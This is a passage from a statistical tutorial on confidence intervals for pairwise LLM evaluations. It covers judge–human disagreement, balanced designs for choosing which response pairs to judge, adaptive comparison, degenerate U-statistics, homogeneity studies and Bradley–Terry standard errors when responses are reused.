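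Suppose the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, equally often in each direction, so the difference between their verdicts has variance 0.2. Suppose also that two differences have correlation 0.1 when their pairs share a response. The table shows the standard error of the average difference (the rectifier) for three ways of choosing the labelled pairs.

| Labelled pairs | Labels | Naive standard error | True standard error |
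|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 50 responses per model, four per response | 200 | 3.2 points | 4.0 points |
| All pairs of 14 responses per model | 196 | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| No response in more than one pair | 50 | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

Labelling every pair in a 14 × 14 block takes almost four times as many labels as the last design, but the estimate is hardly more precise.

The variance formula for prediction-powered inference has a second problem here. It adds the variances of the judge's average and the rectifier as if they were independent, but both come from the same responses. The evaluator can allow for all of this by calculating each pair's contribution to the corrected win rate:

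1. For every pair in the table, subtract the judge's average from its verdict and divide by the number of pairs.
2. For each labelled pair, take the judge's verdict minus the human one, subtract the average of these differences, and divide by the number of labelled pairs. Subtract the result from the pair's value in step 1.
3. As in the dyadic-robust estimator, add the squared totals for each of A's responses and each of B's responses, subtract the squared individual contributions, and take the square root.

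With many independent prompts, the evaluator can instead add up the contributions within each prompt and combine the m totals as for pairs that cross prompts.

Human raters can also be a shared factor. If five people label all the pairs, each person's tastes affect many labels, and the confidence interval describes the preferences of those five people. A claim about people in general requires more raters, with the labels spread among them, and a standard error that also accounts for the correlation between labels from the same rater.

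## How many of the possible pairs are worth judging?

Fifty responses per model make 2,500 pairs, and 200 per model make 40,000. An evaluator who cannot pay for all of them can judge a subset. The average over that subset is an *incomplete U-statistic*, and its expectation is still θ if the evaluator picks the pairs without looking at the responses or verdicts. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (Clémençon, Colin and Bellet, 2016) traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Blom.

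### Pairs drawn at random

The simplest subset consists of N pairs drawn at random from the full table, with replacement. Its variance has two sources.

1. With the table fixed, the draws are independent and each has expectation U, the average of the full table. The variance of one draw is the table's mean squared verdict minus U², which on average equals σ²₁₁ − Var(U). Averaging N draws divides this by N.
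2. U itself varies with the responses, and contributes Var(U).

Adding the two gives the formula that Clémençon and colleagues derive in the same way:

**Variance for N random pairs = (1 − 1/N)·Var(U) + σ²₁₁/N**

With two equally good models, an error-free judge and 50 responses per model, judging 200 random pairs drawn with replacement gives a standard error of 6.8 percentage points. Judging all 2,500 pairs gives 5.8. Drawing the 200 pairs without replacement only reduces the standard error from 6.8 to 6.7.

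Random draws are somewhat wasteful because they use the responses unevenly. In 200 draws, each response appears four times on average, but some appear eight times and about one response per model never appears.

### Balanced designs

A *balanced design* uses every response equally often. Suppose each of the n responses per model takes part in r comparisons and no pair repeats, which makes nr comparisons. Each comparison then shares its A response with r − 1 others and its B response with r − 1 others. Adding up the covariances as for the full table gives

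**Variance = (σ²₁₁/(nr))·[1 + (r − 1)(ρ_A + ρ_B)]**

In terms of the Hoeffding components, this is (σ²₁₀ + σ²₀₁)/n + Var(c)/(nr), so r affects only the interaction term. For a fixed number of comparisons, it is also best to use all responses equally often. A response that appears k times creates k(k − 1) ordered pairs of correlated verdicts, and equal use minimizes the total number of these pairs.

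The table compares designs for two equally good models and an error-free judge.

| Design | Responses per model | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of a small subsample | 14 | 196 | 11.1 points |
| Disjoint pairs (r = 1) | 50 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| Random pairs | 50 | 200 | 6.8 points |
| Balanced, r = 2 | 50 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| Balanced, r = 4 | 50 | 200 | 6.1 points |
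| All pairs | 50 | 2,500 | 5.8 points |

An evaluator would need about 640 random pairs to match the 200 balanced ones. The worst design in the table is to judge every pair of a few responses and ignore the rest. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* proves that, for the same expected number of pairs, the best scheme for sampling pairs is at least as precise as any scheme that samples observations independently and then pairs them up.

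Going from r = 4 to the full table takes 2,300 more judgements and lowers the standard error from 6.1 to 5.8 points. Adding six new responses from each model, with four comparisons per response, gives the same reduction with 24 more judgements.

This conclusion depends on the sharing correlations. If ρ_A + ρ_B is 0.05 instead of 2/3, the standard error is 7.1 points with disjoint pairs, 3.8 with r = 4 and 1.9 with the full table, so judging more pairs is well worth it. A pilot that judges every pair in a small table can show which situation applies.

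One way to build the design for two models is to number each model's responses in the order of generation and compare xᵢ with yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁ and so on up to yᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁, returning to y₁ after yₙ. Another is to shuffle B's responses r times and match them one-to-one with A's each time. A few pairs may repeat, with little effect. *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics* (2022) gives a variance formula for such repeated matchings within a single pool, and its two-model counterpart is (1 − 1/r)·Var(U) + σ²₁₁/(nr). With four shuffles of 50 responses, the standard error is again 6.1 points.

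If each of the n responses in a single pool appears in r pairs, there are nr/2 pairs and the variance is (2σ²₂/(nr))·[1 + 2(r − 1)ρ]. Miglioli and Awan (2025), in *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs*, note that no other design with as many pairs has a smaller variance, and give fast algorithms for constructing such designs. If n is odd and r is even, the evaluator can arrange the responses in a circle and pair each with the next r/2. If n is even, their algorithm pairs the responses in rounds, as in a round-robin tournament, with every response appearing once per round, and the evaluator stops after r rounds.

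Brown and Kildea (1978), in *Reduced U-Statistics and the Hodges-Lehmann Estimator*, proved that averages over balanced sets of pairs have a normal limit, and can be about as efficient as averages over all pairs while using a fraction of the pairs that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Dümbgen and Nordhausen (2023), in *Approximating symmetrized estimators of scatter via balanced incomplete U-statistics*, used nd pairs of n observations to estimate the spread of multivariate data. Their estimators match the all-pairs versions in large samples as long as d grows with n, however slowly.

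### What a response and a judgement cost

Let c_A and c_B be the costs of one response from each model and c_J the cost of one judgement. A balanced design then costs n(c_A + c_B + r·c_J). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

(σ²₁₀ + σ²₀₁ + Var(c)/r)·(c_A + c_B + r·c_J)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best number of comparisons per response:

**r = √( [(c_A + c_B)/c_J] · [(1 − ρ_A − ρ_B)/(ρ_A + ρ_B)] )**

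Each response should appear in more comparisons when responses are expensive or the correlations from sharing a response are weak, and in fewer when the judge is expensive. If the result is below 1, each response should appear once. Randomness in the judge's verdicts adds to the interaction variance and raises r.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, list four models that cost $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in September 2026. Suppose A costs $40, B and the judge each cost $3, a response has 1,000 tokens, and a judgement takes 2,500. A response then costs 4 cents from A and 0.3 cents from B, and a judgement costs 0.75 cents. If the models are equally good and the judge makes no errors, the second factor in the rule is 1/2, so r = √(4.3/0.75 × 1/2) = 1.7.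 The table shows what $5 buys.

| Comparisons per response | Responses per model | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 86 | 172 | 4.9 points |
| 4 | 68 | 272 | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 42 | 420 | 6.5 points |
| All | 23 | 529 | 8.6 points |

An evaluator loses little precision by choosing one or four comparisons instead of two. Judging every possible pair loses much more, because it leaves money for only 23 responses per model.

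A's responses cost 13 times as much as B's, so sampling equal numbers of each is not ideal. With 72 responses from A and 200 from B, the evaluator can judge each B response once and each A response two or three times. This design also costs about $5 and lowers the standard error to 4.5 points.

With the $0.16 model as the judge, the best r rises to about 7, though a cheaper judge may make more mistakes. If people judge the pairs and each label costs a dollar, r is well below 1, so every response should appear only once. At the original prices, r is 10 if ρ_A + ρ_B is only 0.05.

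All these figures are for a single prompt. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new prompts should first consider spending the money on more prompts, if they are available.

### The standard error of a partial design

Disjoint pairs share no responses, so the ordinary formula, s/√n, is correct for their verdicts. The Wilson interval and Hoeffding's inequality are also valid, with n as the sample size. Judging only disjoint pairs therefore gives a simple, defensible error bar with 2,450 fewer judgements, but the standard error is 7.1 points instead of 5.8. The evaluator has to fix the pairing before seeing any verdicts, for instance by matching responses in the order they were generated.

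For r above 1, the calculation has to include the covariances between comparisons that share a response. With N = nr comparisons:

1. Subtract the average verdict from every verdict to get the deviations.
2. Add up the deviations for each A response and for each B response. Square these totals and add them.
3. Subtract the sum of the squared individual deviations, because step 2 included each of them twice.
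4. Divide by N(N − 2r + 1) and take the square root.

This is the dyadic-robust estimator with a small-sample correction. The factor N − 2r + 1 is the number of comparisons that share no response with a given comparison, and it makes the variance estimate unbiased for a balanced design. The estimator reduces to the ordinary formula when r = 1 and to the earlier estimate from disjoint comparisons when r = n. If responses appear different numbers of times, the evaluator can divide by N² instead, which makes the estimate slightly too small on average.

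For example, if we judge only eight pairs from the earlier 4 × 4 table, xᵢ with yᵢ and yᵢ₊₁, model A wins four of them, so every deviation is ½ or −½. The totals are 1, 1, −1 and −1 for A's responses and 0, 1, 0 and −1 for B's, and the squares of all eight totals add up to 6. Subtracting 8 × ¼ leaves 4, and dividing by 8 × 5 gives a variance of 0.1. The standard error is therefore 0.32, compared with 0.18 from the naive formula.

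The delete-one jackknife is less suitable here because it counts the variance of a single verdict once too often. This error is small in a full table but large when r is small. For two equally good models and an error-free judge, the jackknife standard error is about 41% too large with r = 1, 15% with r = 4 and 7% with r = 10. Juergens's consistency result for randomly chosen pairs likewise assumes that each response appears in many pairs.

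### Favouring informative pairs

The evaluator can also give some pairs a higher chance of selection than others. To keep the average unbiased, the evaluator divides each selected kernel value by its pair's selection probability, adds the results, and divides the total by the number of possible pairs. *Doing well with less!* derives the best selection probabilities for a kernel that takes a lot of computation when a proxy that takes little is available. These probabilities are proportional to the square root of the expected squared kernel value, given the proxy.

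The gain can be very large when most kernel values are close to zero. In one synthetic test, 0.9% of the pairs supplied 93% of the total, and choosing pairs with the proxy reduced the variance up to 121-fold compared with uniform sampling. An evaluator could use this method to estimate how often two responses are near-copies, with cosine similarity as the proxy and a language model as the judge. When a win rate is near one half, no small set of pairs supplies most of the total, so the gain should be much smaller. Even perfect selection cannot reduce the variance below Var(U), because the responses themselves still vary.

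### Choosing comparisons as results arrive

Adaptive evaluation uses earlier verdicts to choose the next comparison, which can bias a plain average. Suppose an evaluator compares each of A's responses with a new response from B, and compares those that lose with a second new response from B. If the models are equally good and the judge makes no errors, half of A's responses win their first comparison. Only a third of the rest win their second, because responses that lose once tend to be weak. Each response therefore averages 2/3 of a win from 1.5 comparisons, for a win rate of 44% instead of 50%. Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias, and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

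Weighting can fix this only if winners also have some chance of a second comparison, because no weight can replace missing verdicts. If that chance is 0.2, each of their second verdicts counts five times, and the two rounds together average 50% again.

Sargent and colleagues measured the effect on coverage. They simulated 10,000 comparisons among ten models, with a reward model in place of human voters. They then estimated Bradley–Terry scores, which summarize each model's strength in one number. Each rule below picked a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time. The table shows the lowest coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the difference between any two models' scores.

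| Rule for the other 90% of comparisons | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the five current leaders | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly models with similar scores | 50% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% |

The 2024 rule does well without weights because it spreads comparisons almost evenly. The theory behind the weighted intervals requires that every pair of models have a minimum selection probability and that the selection rule stabilize over time. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if a pair's selection probability shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can keep the usual 1/√T precision, where T is the total number of comparisons. Each simulated comparison uses a new prompt. If an adaptive design reuses responses instead, the weights remove the selection bias, but the standard error must also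 include the covariance between comparisons that share a response.

Adaptive choice is most useful when the evaluator wants a decision rather than an estimate. In a separate test from the same study, the goal was to certify which of the ten models was best. Human votes alone achieved this in 38% of trials with uniform sampling, and in 52% when sampling concentrated on models whose status was still undecided.

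*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting scheme called an *e-process* to decide when to stop judging. The evaluator starts a score at 1 and multiplies it after each verdict, for example by 1.2 if model A wins and by 0.8 if it loses. If A is no better than B, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can check it after every verdict and stop once it reaches 20. With these factors, 17 straight wins are enough. A second score tracks the evidence for B.

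The procedure uses a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference, favours those prompts, and weights the results to compensate. Poor predictions slow the procedure down but do not raise its error rate. The procedure produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. Its guarantee covers only the choice of the better model, so it does not give an interval for the win rate. It also assumes that, given the prompt, each verdict is independent of earlier ones. Reusing a response violates this assumption unless the claim is only about the stored responses.

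Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *UNICBE*, take almost the opposite approach and spread comparisons as evenly as possible over models and prompts, while also favouring uncertain pairs of models. On AlpacaEval, this needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random selection for the same accuracy, and over 50% fewer when new models kept joining. They measured accuracy by the error of the estimated win rates and by correlation with the full results, not by the coverage of intervals. By default, UNICBE always picks the comparison with the highest priority, so every other comparison has a selection probability of zero at that step. An evaluator who wants weighted intervals would have to use its random version and record the probabilities.

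## When does the usual confidence interval fail?

The usual 95% interval works when the first-order projections account for most of the variance and there are enough responses for the average of those projections to be roughly normally distributed.

A U-statistic is *degenerate* when its first-order projection has zero variance, which means every response has the same expected kernel value against a random opponent. For kernels that take more than two responses, Ferguson also defines an order of degeneracy, which is k when σ²₁ through σ²ₖ are zero and σ²ₖ₊₁ is not.

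### Degeneracy in a yes-or-no question

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and an evaluator measures its consistency by the share of pairs of answers that agree. A "yes" agrees with half of all other answers on average, and so does a "no", so the projection is zero. Only one term of the single-pool variance formula remains:

Var(U) = 2σ²₂/(n(n − 1))

The standard error now shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 50 answers it is only 1.4 percentage points.

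The distribution of the error changes too. If we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, the kernel xy is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. Ferguson derives the limit for this kernel whenever X has mean zero and variance σ²:

1. The square of ΣXᵢ contains every XᵢXⱼ with i ≠ j, plus every Xᵢ². Subtracting the squares and dividing by n gives (n − 1)·U = (ΣXᵢ/√n)² − (1/n)·ΣXᵢ².
2. By the central limit theorem, ΣXᵢ/√n approaches σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable.
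3. By the law of large numbers, (1/n)·ΣXᵢ² approaches σ².
4. Therefore n·U approaches σ²(Z² − 1).

This limit is skewed, with a lower bound of −σ² and no upper bound. If an evaluator uses the correct standard error and normal cutoffs to test whether the answers agree more often than chance, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 6.8% of large evaluations, and a test at the 1% level does so in 3.8%.

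Estimating the standard error causes another problem. If 50 answers split 25 to 25, each one agrees with 24 of the other 49. All the answers then have the same mean agreement, so the jackknife standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 49.0%, which excludes the true value of 50%. This split occurs in 11% of evaluations, so coverage is 89%. In very large samples coverage is 81%, even though the jackknife variance averages twice the true variance. The jackknife estimate is close to zero when ΣXᵢ is close to zero, which is also when U is at its lowest.

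For other kernels the limit is a weighted sum of such terms. Ferguson's next example is a·f(x)f(y) + b·g(x)g(y), where f and g are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. Its limit is a(Z₁² − 1) + b(Z₂² − 1). Any symmetric kernel with a finite expected square has an expansion of this kind, possibly with infinitely many terms. Wei and colleagues state the general result for degenerate averages over pairs:

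n(U − θ) → Σ λⱼ(Zⱼ² − 1)

The weights λⱼ are the *eigenvalues* of the centred kernel, the numbers that satisfy E[(h(x, X) − θ)·f(X)] = λⱼ·f(x) for some nonzero function f. One dominant weight makes the limit strongly skewed, while many small weights of similar size make it almost normal.

*Uniform inference for U-statistics of exchangeable arrays under degeneracy* (Le Minh, 2026) gives the corresponding limit for two models. If the judge is deterministic, √(n₁n₂)·(U − θ) approaches Σ λⱼZⱼWⱼ, where the Zⱼ come from A's responses and the Wⱼ from B's.

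### Judges with circular preferences

In the earlier example, three equally common styles beat each other in a circle. That case is degenerate because every response has an expected score of one half. A single verdict has variance 1/6, so with 50 responses per model the standard error is 0.8 points.

The limiting sum has two terms of equal weight and follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.12, and the usual 1.96 gives 93.8% coverage. For a 99% interval, the correct multiplier is 3.26, and the usual 2.58 gives 97.4% coverage.

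These figures assume a known standard error. Using the row-and-column estimate instead makes the interval too wide here, with coverage above 99.9%. The estimate is small only when both models' samples happen to contain nearly equal numbers of the three styles, and the win rate is then also very close to one half.

Real judges rarely come near this extreme. In their study of judge consistency, Feng and colleagues had each judge give 30 verdicts per question, then counted the minimum number that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. When all six answers came from one model, the thirteen judges' averages ranged from 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 8.9 for Llama 3.1 8B.

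Most of these changes come from presentation order rather than circular preferences. A pair whose verdict flips when the answers swap places needs at least one change by itself. Subtracting one change per flipped pair leaves 0.3 changes per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 0.9 for any judge. Breaking a cycle among pairs with stable verdicts takes at least two changes, so such cycles appear in fewer than half of the questions. The true number of cycles may be higher, because the count resolves each flipped pair in whichever direction best fits a ranking.

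Human annotators were not clearly better. On a sample of the same questions the remainder was 1.5 changes, though different people judged the two orders of each pair. Feng and colleagues think the judges are inconsistent partly because their criteria shift from pair to pair. When a judge first wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, the number of required changes fell by 11%.

Occasional cycles do not make a win rate degenerate, because they would have to cancel out for every response. With 50 responses per model, the interaction accounts for half of the variance only if the standard deviation of the responses' true win rates is as low as 5 percentage points. In the example of an error-free judge, it is 29 points.

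### Mean cosine similarity

Mean similarity has a convenient closed form. Suppose each response's embedding x has length one, and let x̄ be the average of the n embeddings. The squared length of the sum of the embeddings is n plus the cosines of all ordered pairs, so the mean cosine is

U = (n·|x̄|² − 1)/(n − 1)

An evaluator can therefore compute it without forming any pairs. If μ is the expected embedding, then θ = |μ|², and the Hoeffding decomposition of one cosine is

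x·y = |μ|² + (x·μ − |μ|²) + (y·μ − |μ|²) + (x − μ)·(y − μ)

The projection depends on the response only through x·μ, so the statistic is degenerate when x·μ is the same for every response. This happens when μ = 0, for instance when the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, but it can also happen when μ is not zero.

Responses to one prompt are far from the first case, because a mean cosine of 0.8 implies that μ has length 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. The interaction also matters little. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports that the embeddings of one model's 50 responses to one topic had a total variance of about 0.19, spread over the equivalent of about nine equally important directions. The interaction variance is the total variance squared, divided by the number of directions, or 0.19²/9 ≈ 0.004. It contributes a standard error of 0.002 to the mean cosine,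 far below the 0.014 in the earlier example of 50 responses.

### What the homogeneity studies treated as a sample

In studies of how similar language models' outputs are, the choice of sampling unit has mattered much more than degeneracy. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* collected 50 responses from each of 15 models to each of 12 requests for a metaphor. Its average within-model cosine of 0.805 combines 180 sets of 1,225 pairs. The paper gives no interval for this average. For its other diversity measures, it computes intervals over the 12 topics for averages across topics, and leaves out one model at a time for single-topic results.

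The topic averages run from 0.741 for food to 0.854 for time. Treating the topics as the sample gives a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.83 for the overall mean. If each set of 50 responses has a standard error of 0.014, as in that example, the standard error for new responses to the same topics would be 0.001, and the interval would be about a tenth as wide. A claim about metaphors in general needs the wider interval, although the researchers chose the topics in advance rather than at random. That interval includes 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* described as typically exceeded, and six of the 12 topics were above 0.8.

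*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 responses from each of 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts in 13 languages. For each pair of models, it averaged all 2,500 cosines between their responses to each prompt. The 253 pairs produce almost 247 million cosines across all prompts, and a standard error based on that count would be practically zero.

Davey and colleagues instead reduced each prompt to one number, such as the models' average similarity minus the similarity of human answers to the same prompt. They computed one interval by resampling prompts and another by resampling whole languages and then prompts.

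| Difference in mean cosine | Estimate | Interval from prompts | Interval from languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, minus different people | 0.200 | 0.186 to 0.214 | 0.169 to 0.228 |
| Different models, minus different people | 0.093 | 0.078 to 0.108 | 0.055 to 0.126 |
| Same model, minus different models | 0.107 | 0.102 to 0.111 | not reported |

Most prompts had only about three human answers. An average over three pairs is still unbiased, and the spread between prompts already includes its extra variance, so the comparison with 50 model responses is fair. The researchers acknowledge that the first row is less fair for another reason. Nobody can resample a person, so it compares one model with several people.

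Both kinds of interval treat the 23 models as fixed, so they do not support a claim about language models in general. In 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than the human answers, but the pairs share models, so they are not 253 separate pieces of evidence. All eight exceptions involve Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English.

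### Testing whether two models write alike

Two models can have the same mean embedding and still differ in how varied their outputs are. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a similarity function k, often one that decreases with the distance between two embeddings, and compares similarity within each model with similarity across the two:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)]

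Here X and X′ are independent responses from A, and Y and Y′ are independent responses from B. With cosine similarity as k, MMD² is the squared distance between the two mean embeddings. With a Gaussian function of distance as k, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

If A's and B's outputs have the same distribution, any given response is on average as similar to A's outputs as to B's, so the terms cancel and the projection is zero. The null hypothesis is therefore a degenerate case, in which normal cutoffs are unreliable.

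Wei and colleagues show that the estimate can be degenerate even when MMD is positive, contrary to informal claims in several earlier papers. With cosine similarity, this happens if the response embeddings vary only in directions perpendicular to the difference between the two models' mean embeddings. A positive MMD rules out degeneracy if k is continuous and bounded, the outputs vary, and the two models can produce at least one text in common.

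Evaluators usually avoid the limiting distribution and set the cutoff with a *permutation test*:

1. Compute the estimate of MMD² from the two sets of responses.
2. Pool the responses, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the estimate.
3. Repeat this many times, and reject the hypothesis of equal distributions if the original estimate exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

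If the distributions are equal, the labels "A" and "B" carry no information, so the original estimate is no more likely to be extreme than a shuffled one. With several prompts, the evaluator should shuffle responses only within each prompt.

### Small samples

A win rate can be far from degenerate and still have a poor interval. If two equally good models, A and B, each give five responses and the judge makes no errors, there are 252 equally likely arrangements of A's and B's from best to worst. Enumerating them gives the exact coverage of three nominal 95% intervals, all of which use the row-and-column standard error.

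| Interval | Coverage of the true win rate |
|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | 90.5% |
| 2.78 standard errors, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom | 94.4% |
| Logit interval, with the cautious Wilson interval if one model wins every comparison | 98.4% |

Using the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the smaller number of responses minus one, corrects most of the problem. But five responses still provide little information. Even the narrowest of these intervals excludes 50% only if A wins at least 21 of the 25 comparisons.

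**The usual interval can fail when the win rate is near 0 or 1.** Suppose 2% of A's responses are empty and lose every comparison, while the rest always win. The true win rate is 98%. With 50 responses per model, A's sample has a 36% chance of containing no empty responses. The score is then 100%, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval misses the true value. Coverage is therefore 64%. The logit and Wilson intervals in the table avoid the problem in this example.

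Near-copies are not a problem for the usual confidence interval if the models generated them independently. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 525 of the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor for time compared it to a river. Removing the repetitions would make the models look more varied than they are.

Near-copies bias the standard error if they have a common source, as when someone rewords each of ten drafts five times. The evaluator then has ten independent responses, not 50. If two equally good models are both sampled this way and the judge makes no errors, the true standard error is about 13 percentage points, but treating the 50 responses as independent gives about 6. The evaluator can correct this by averaging the rows that come from the same draft, and likewise the columns, before computing their spread.

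### Intervals for possibly degenerate scores

An evaluator usually does not know whether a score is degenerate, and Le Minh shows when this does not matter. The theory covers averages over two-way tables, including all-pairs win rates, and allows each cell its own random variation, such as a judge's variation between calls.

If the projections are zero, the interaction and the judge's random variation both contribute variance of order 1/(n₁n₂). The judge's random errors are independent, so their average is approximately normal, but the interaction components are only uncorrelated, and their average can have one of the non-normal limits above. The normal interval is therefore safe when the interaction's share of the total variance tends to zero, whether or not the projections are zero.

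Under that condition, Le Minh proves that the score is approximately normal and that the ratio of the unbiased variance estimate from disjoint comparisons to the true variance tends to one. Both results hold even if the projections shrink as the sample grows. The proof also requires fourth moments to be bounded relative to the variance, which excludes components dominated by increasingly rare responses.

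For two equally good models with 50 responses each and an error-free judge, the interaction's share is 1%. For a coin-flip judge it is zero, so the score is degenerate, but the normal interval still works. The jackknife would double the estimated variance there and raise coverage to 99.4%. For the circular judge without random variation, the share is 100%. The unbiased variance estimate is then negative in about 26% of large evaluations, and Le Minh's rule is to report the whole range from 0 to 1 when that happens.

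The condition is not strictly necessary, because an interaction that spreads over more and more independent directions also has a normal limit. But if the interaction keeps roughly the same form as the sample grows, the interval is reliable only when the interaction's share of the variance shrinks to zero.

A single table is not enough to establish that the condition holds. With one verdict per pair, an interaction and random variation in the judge can produce the same average products of verdicts. Repeating the judge's calls on some pairs helps distinguish the two, since an interaction persists across calls. A better variance formula would not remove the difficulty. Le Minh cites Menzel's example of a table of products XᵢZⱼ, for which no estimator is accurate across all cases from degenerate to non-degenerate.

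The alternative is to divide the table into independent blocks:

1. Split A's responses at random into K groups and B's into K groups, and pair the groups.
2. Compute the win rate within each pair of groups. The K results share no responses, so they are independent.
3. Compute their mean and their sample variance S².

Le Minh's conservative test keeps the win rate from the full table. It replaces the variance estimate with S²/K if S²/K is larger, where K is the number of blocks and S is the standard deviation of their results. It then multiplies the standard error by 1/√0.05 = 4.47 instead of 1.96. A simpler option is to report the mean of the block results with its ordinary standard error, S/√K. Le Minh proves that this mean is approximately normal with or without degeneracy, provided the number of blocks grows, but more slowly than the number of responses.

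The table shows typical 95% margins of error for 50 responses per model. The block methods use ten blocks of five responses per model, and the margin for the block mean uses the t distribution.

| Method | Error-free judge, equally good models | Circular preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full table, with the true standard error and the correct limit | 11 points | 1.7 points |
| Mean of the blocks | 14 points | 5.8 points |
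| Conservative test | 27 points | 12 points |

With ten blocks, the conservative margin is always at least about twice the block mean's, so the block mean is the better choice for a 95% interval. It also needs only 250 verdicts instead of 2,500. In the ordinary case it is only slightly less precise than the full table, but it is much less precise under circular preferences, where the full table would be exceptionally precise.

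Le Minh also describes a diagnostic that chooses between the conservative test and the normal one. The general version takes too much computation for all but small tables, and the faster version needs further assumptions. For a win rate, the evaluator can start by subtracting the estimated interaction variance divided by n₂ from s²_row, and the same variance divided by n₁ from s²_col. If both results are clearly above zero, the row-and-column interval is adequate. If they are close to zero or negative, the block mean is safer.

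## What happens when reused responses feed a ranking of many models?

In a common leaderboard design, each of M models answers every prompt once, and a judge compares all M(M − 1)/2 pairs of responses to each prompt. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, paired the outputs of nine models on each of 63,812 test items, which made 36 pairs per item and 2,297,232 pairs in total. Each output appears in eight pairs, so the verdicts on those pairs are dependent, and this dependence carries over to the ratings computed from them.

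### From verdicts to ratings

The simplest rating is a model's average win rate against the other models, with half credit for ties. Statisticians call this the *Borda score*.

The *Bradley–Terry model* instead gives each model a strength u and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

A lead of 0.5 means a 62% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every strength changes no probability, so evaluators often make the strengths sum to zero, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. They usually estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. At these values, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, counting a tie as half a win.

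If the judge compares every pair of models equally often, the Bradley–Terry model and the average win rate give the same ranking, because more wins always mean a higher Bradley–Terry strength. The rankings can differ when some models face stronger opponents than others, because only the Bradley–Terry model accounts for the opponents' strength. No set of strengths can represent cyclic preferences, but the average win rate is still well defined for them. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define both ratings directly from the win probabilities on each prompt, so both remain meaningful when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. They treat all the verdicts on one prompt as a single observation.

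### Why the standard errors come out too small

The Bradley–Terry likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the individual verdicts, as if they were independent. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) write it in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* as a product over pairs of models, using only each pair's counts of wins, losses and ties. These counts do not record which verdicts involved the same response. Fang and colleagues note that statistical analyses often assume that outcomes are independent once the set of comparisons is fixed.

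Reused responses violate the independence assumption, but the estimated strengths are still sensible because matching expected wins to actual wins does not require independence. The usual standard errors are unreliable, however, because they come from the curvature of the likelihood (how sharply it falls on either side of its maximum), and every verdict adds to that curvature as if it were separate evidence.

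When the models are equally strong, a model's estimated strength is nearly proportional to its total wins. Each verdict on one of its responses shares that response with M − 2 of the model's other verdicts, so the true variance of the estimated strength is 1 + (M − 2)ρ times the naive variance, where ρ is the sharing correlation. With an error-free judge, ρ is 1/3 and the ratio is (M + 1)/3. The same ratio applies to the variance of the difference between two models' estimated strengths.

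| Models | Pairs per prompt | True standard error divided by naive | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.3 | 87% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 72% |
| 20 | 190 | 2.6 | 54% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 4.1 | 37% |

Adding prompts shrinks the naive and the true standard errors at the same rate, so their ratio and the coverage do not change. But in a table for a single prompt, adding responses lowers coverage.

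### Summing by prompt before squaring

The *sandwich variance* uses the observed variation between prompts instead of assuming independence. For m prompts and a fitted Bradley–Terry model, the calculation has five steps.

1. Subtract the fitted win probability from each verdict. Credit this residual to the first model and its negative to the second.
2. On each prompt p, add up the residuals of each model. This gives a column gₚ of M totals.
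3. Add up the matrices gₚgₚᵀ over all prompts and multiply by m/(m − 1). Call the result V.
4. Form the curvature matrix H. Its entry for models i and j is minus the sum of q(1 − q) over their comparisons, where q is the fitted win probability, and the diagonal entries make every row sum to zero.
5. The covariance matrix of the strengths is H⁻VH⁻, where H⁻ is the inverse of H among strengths that sum to zero.

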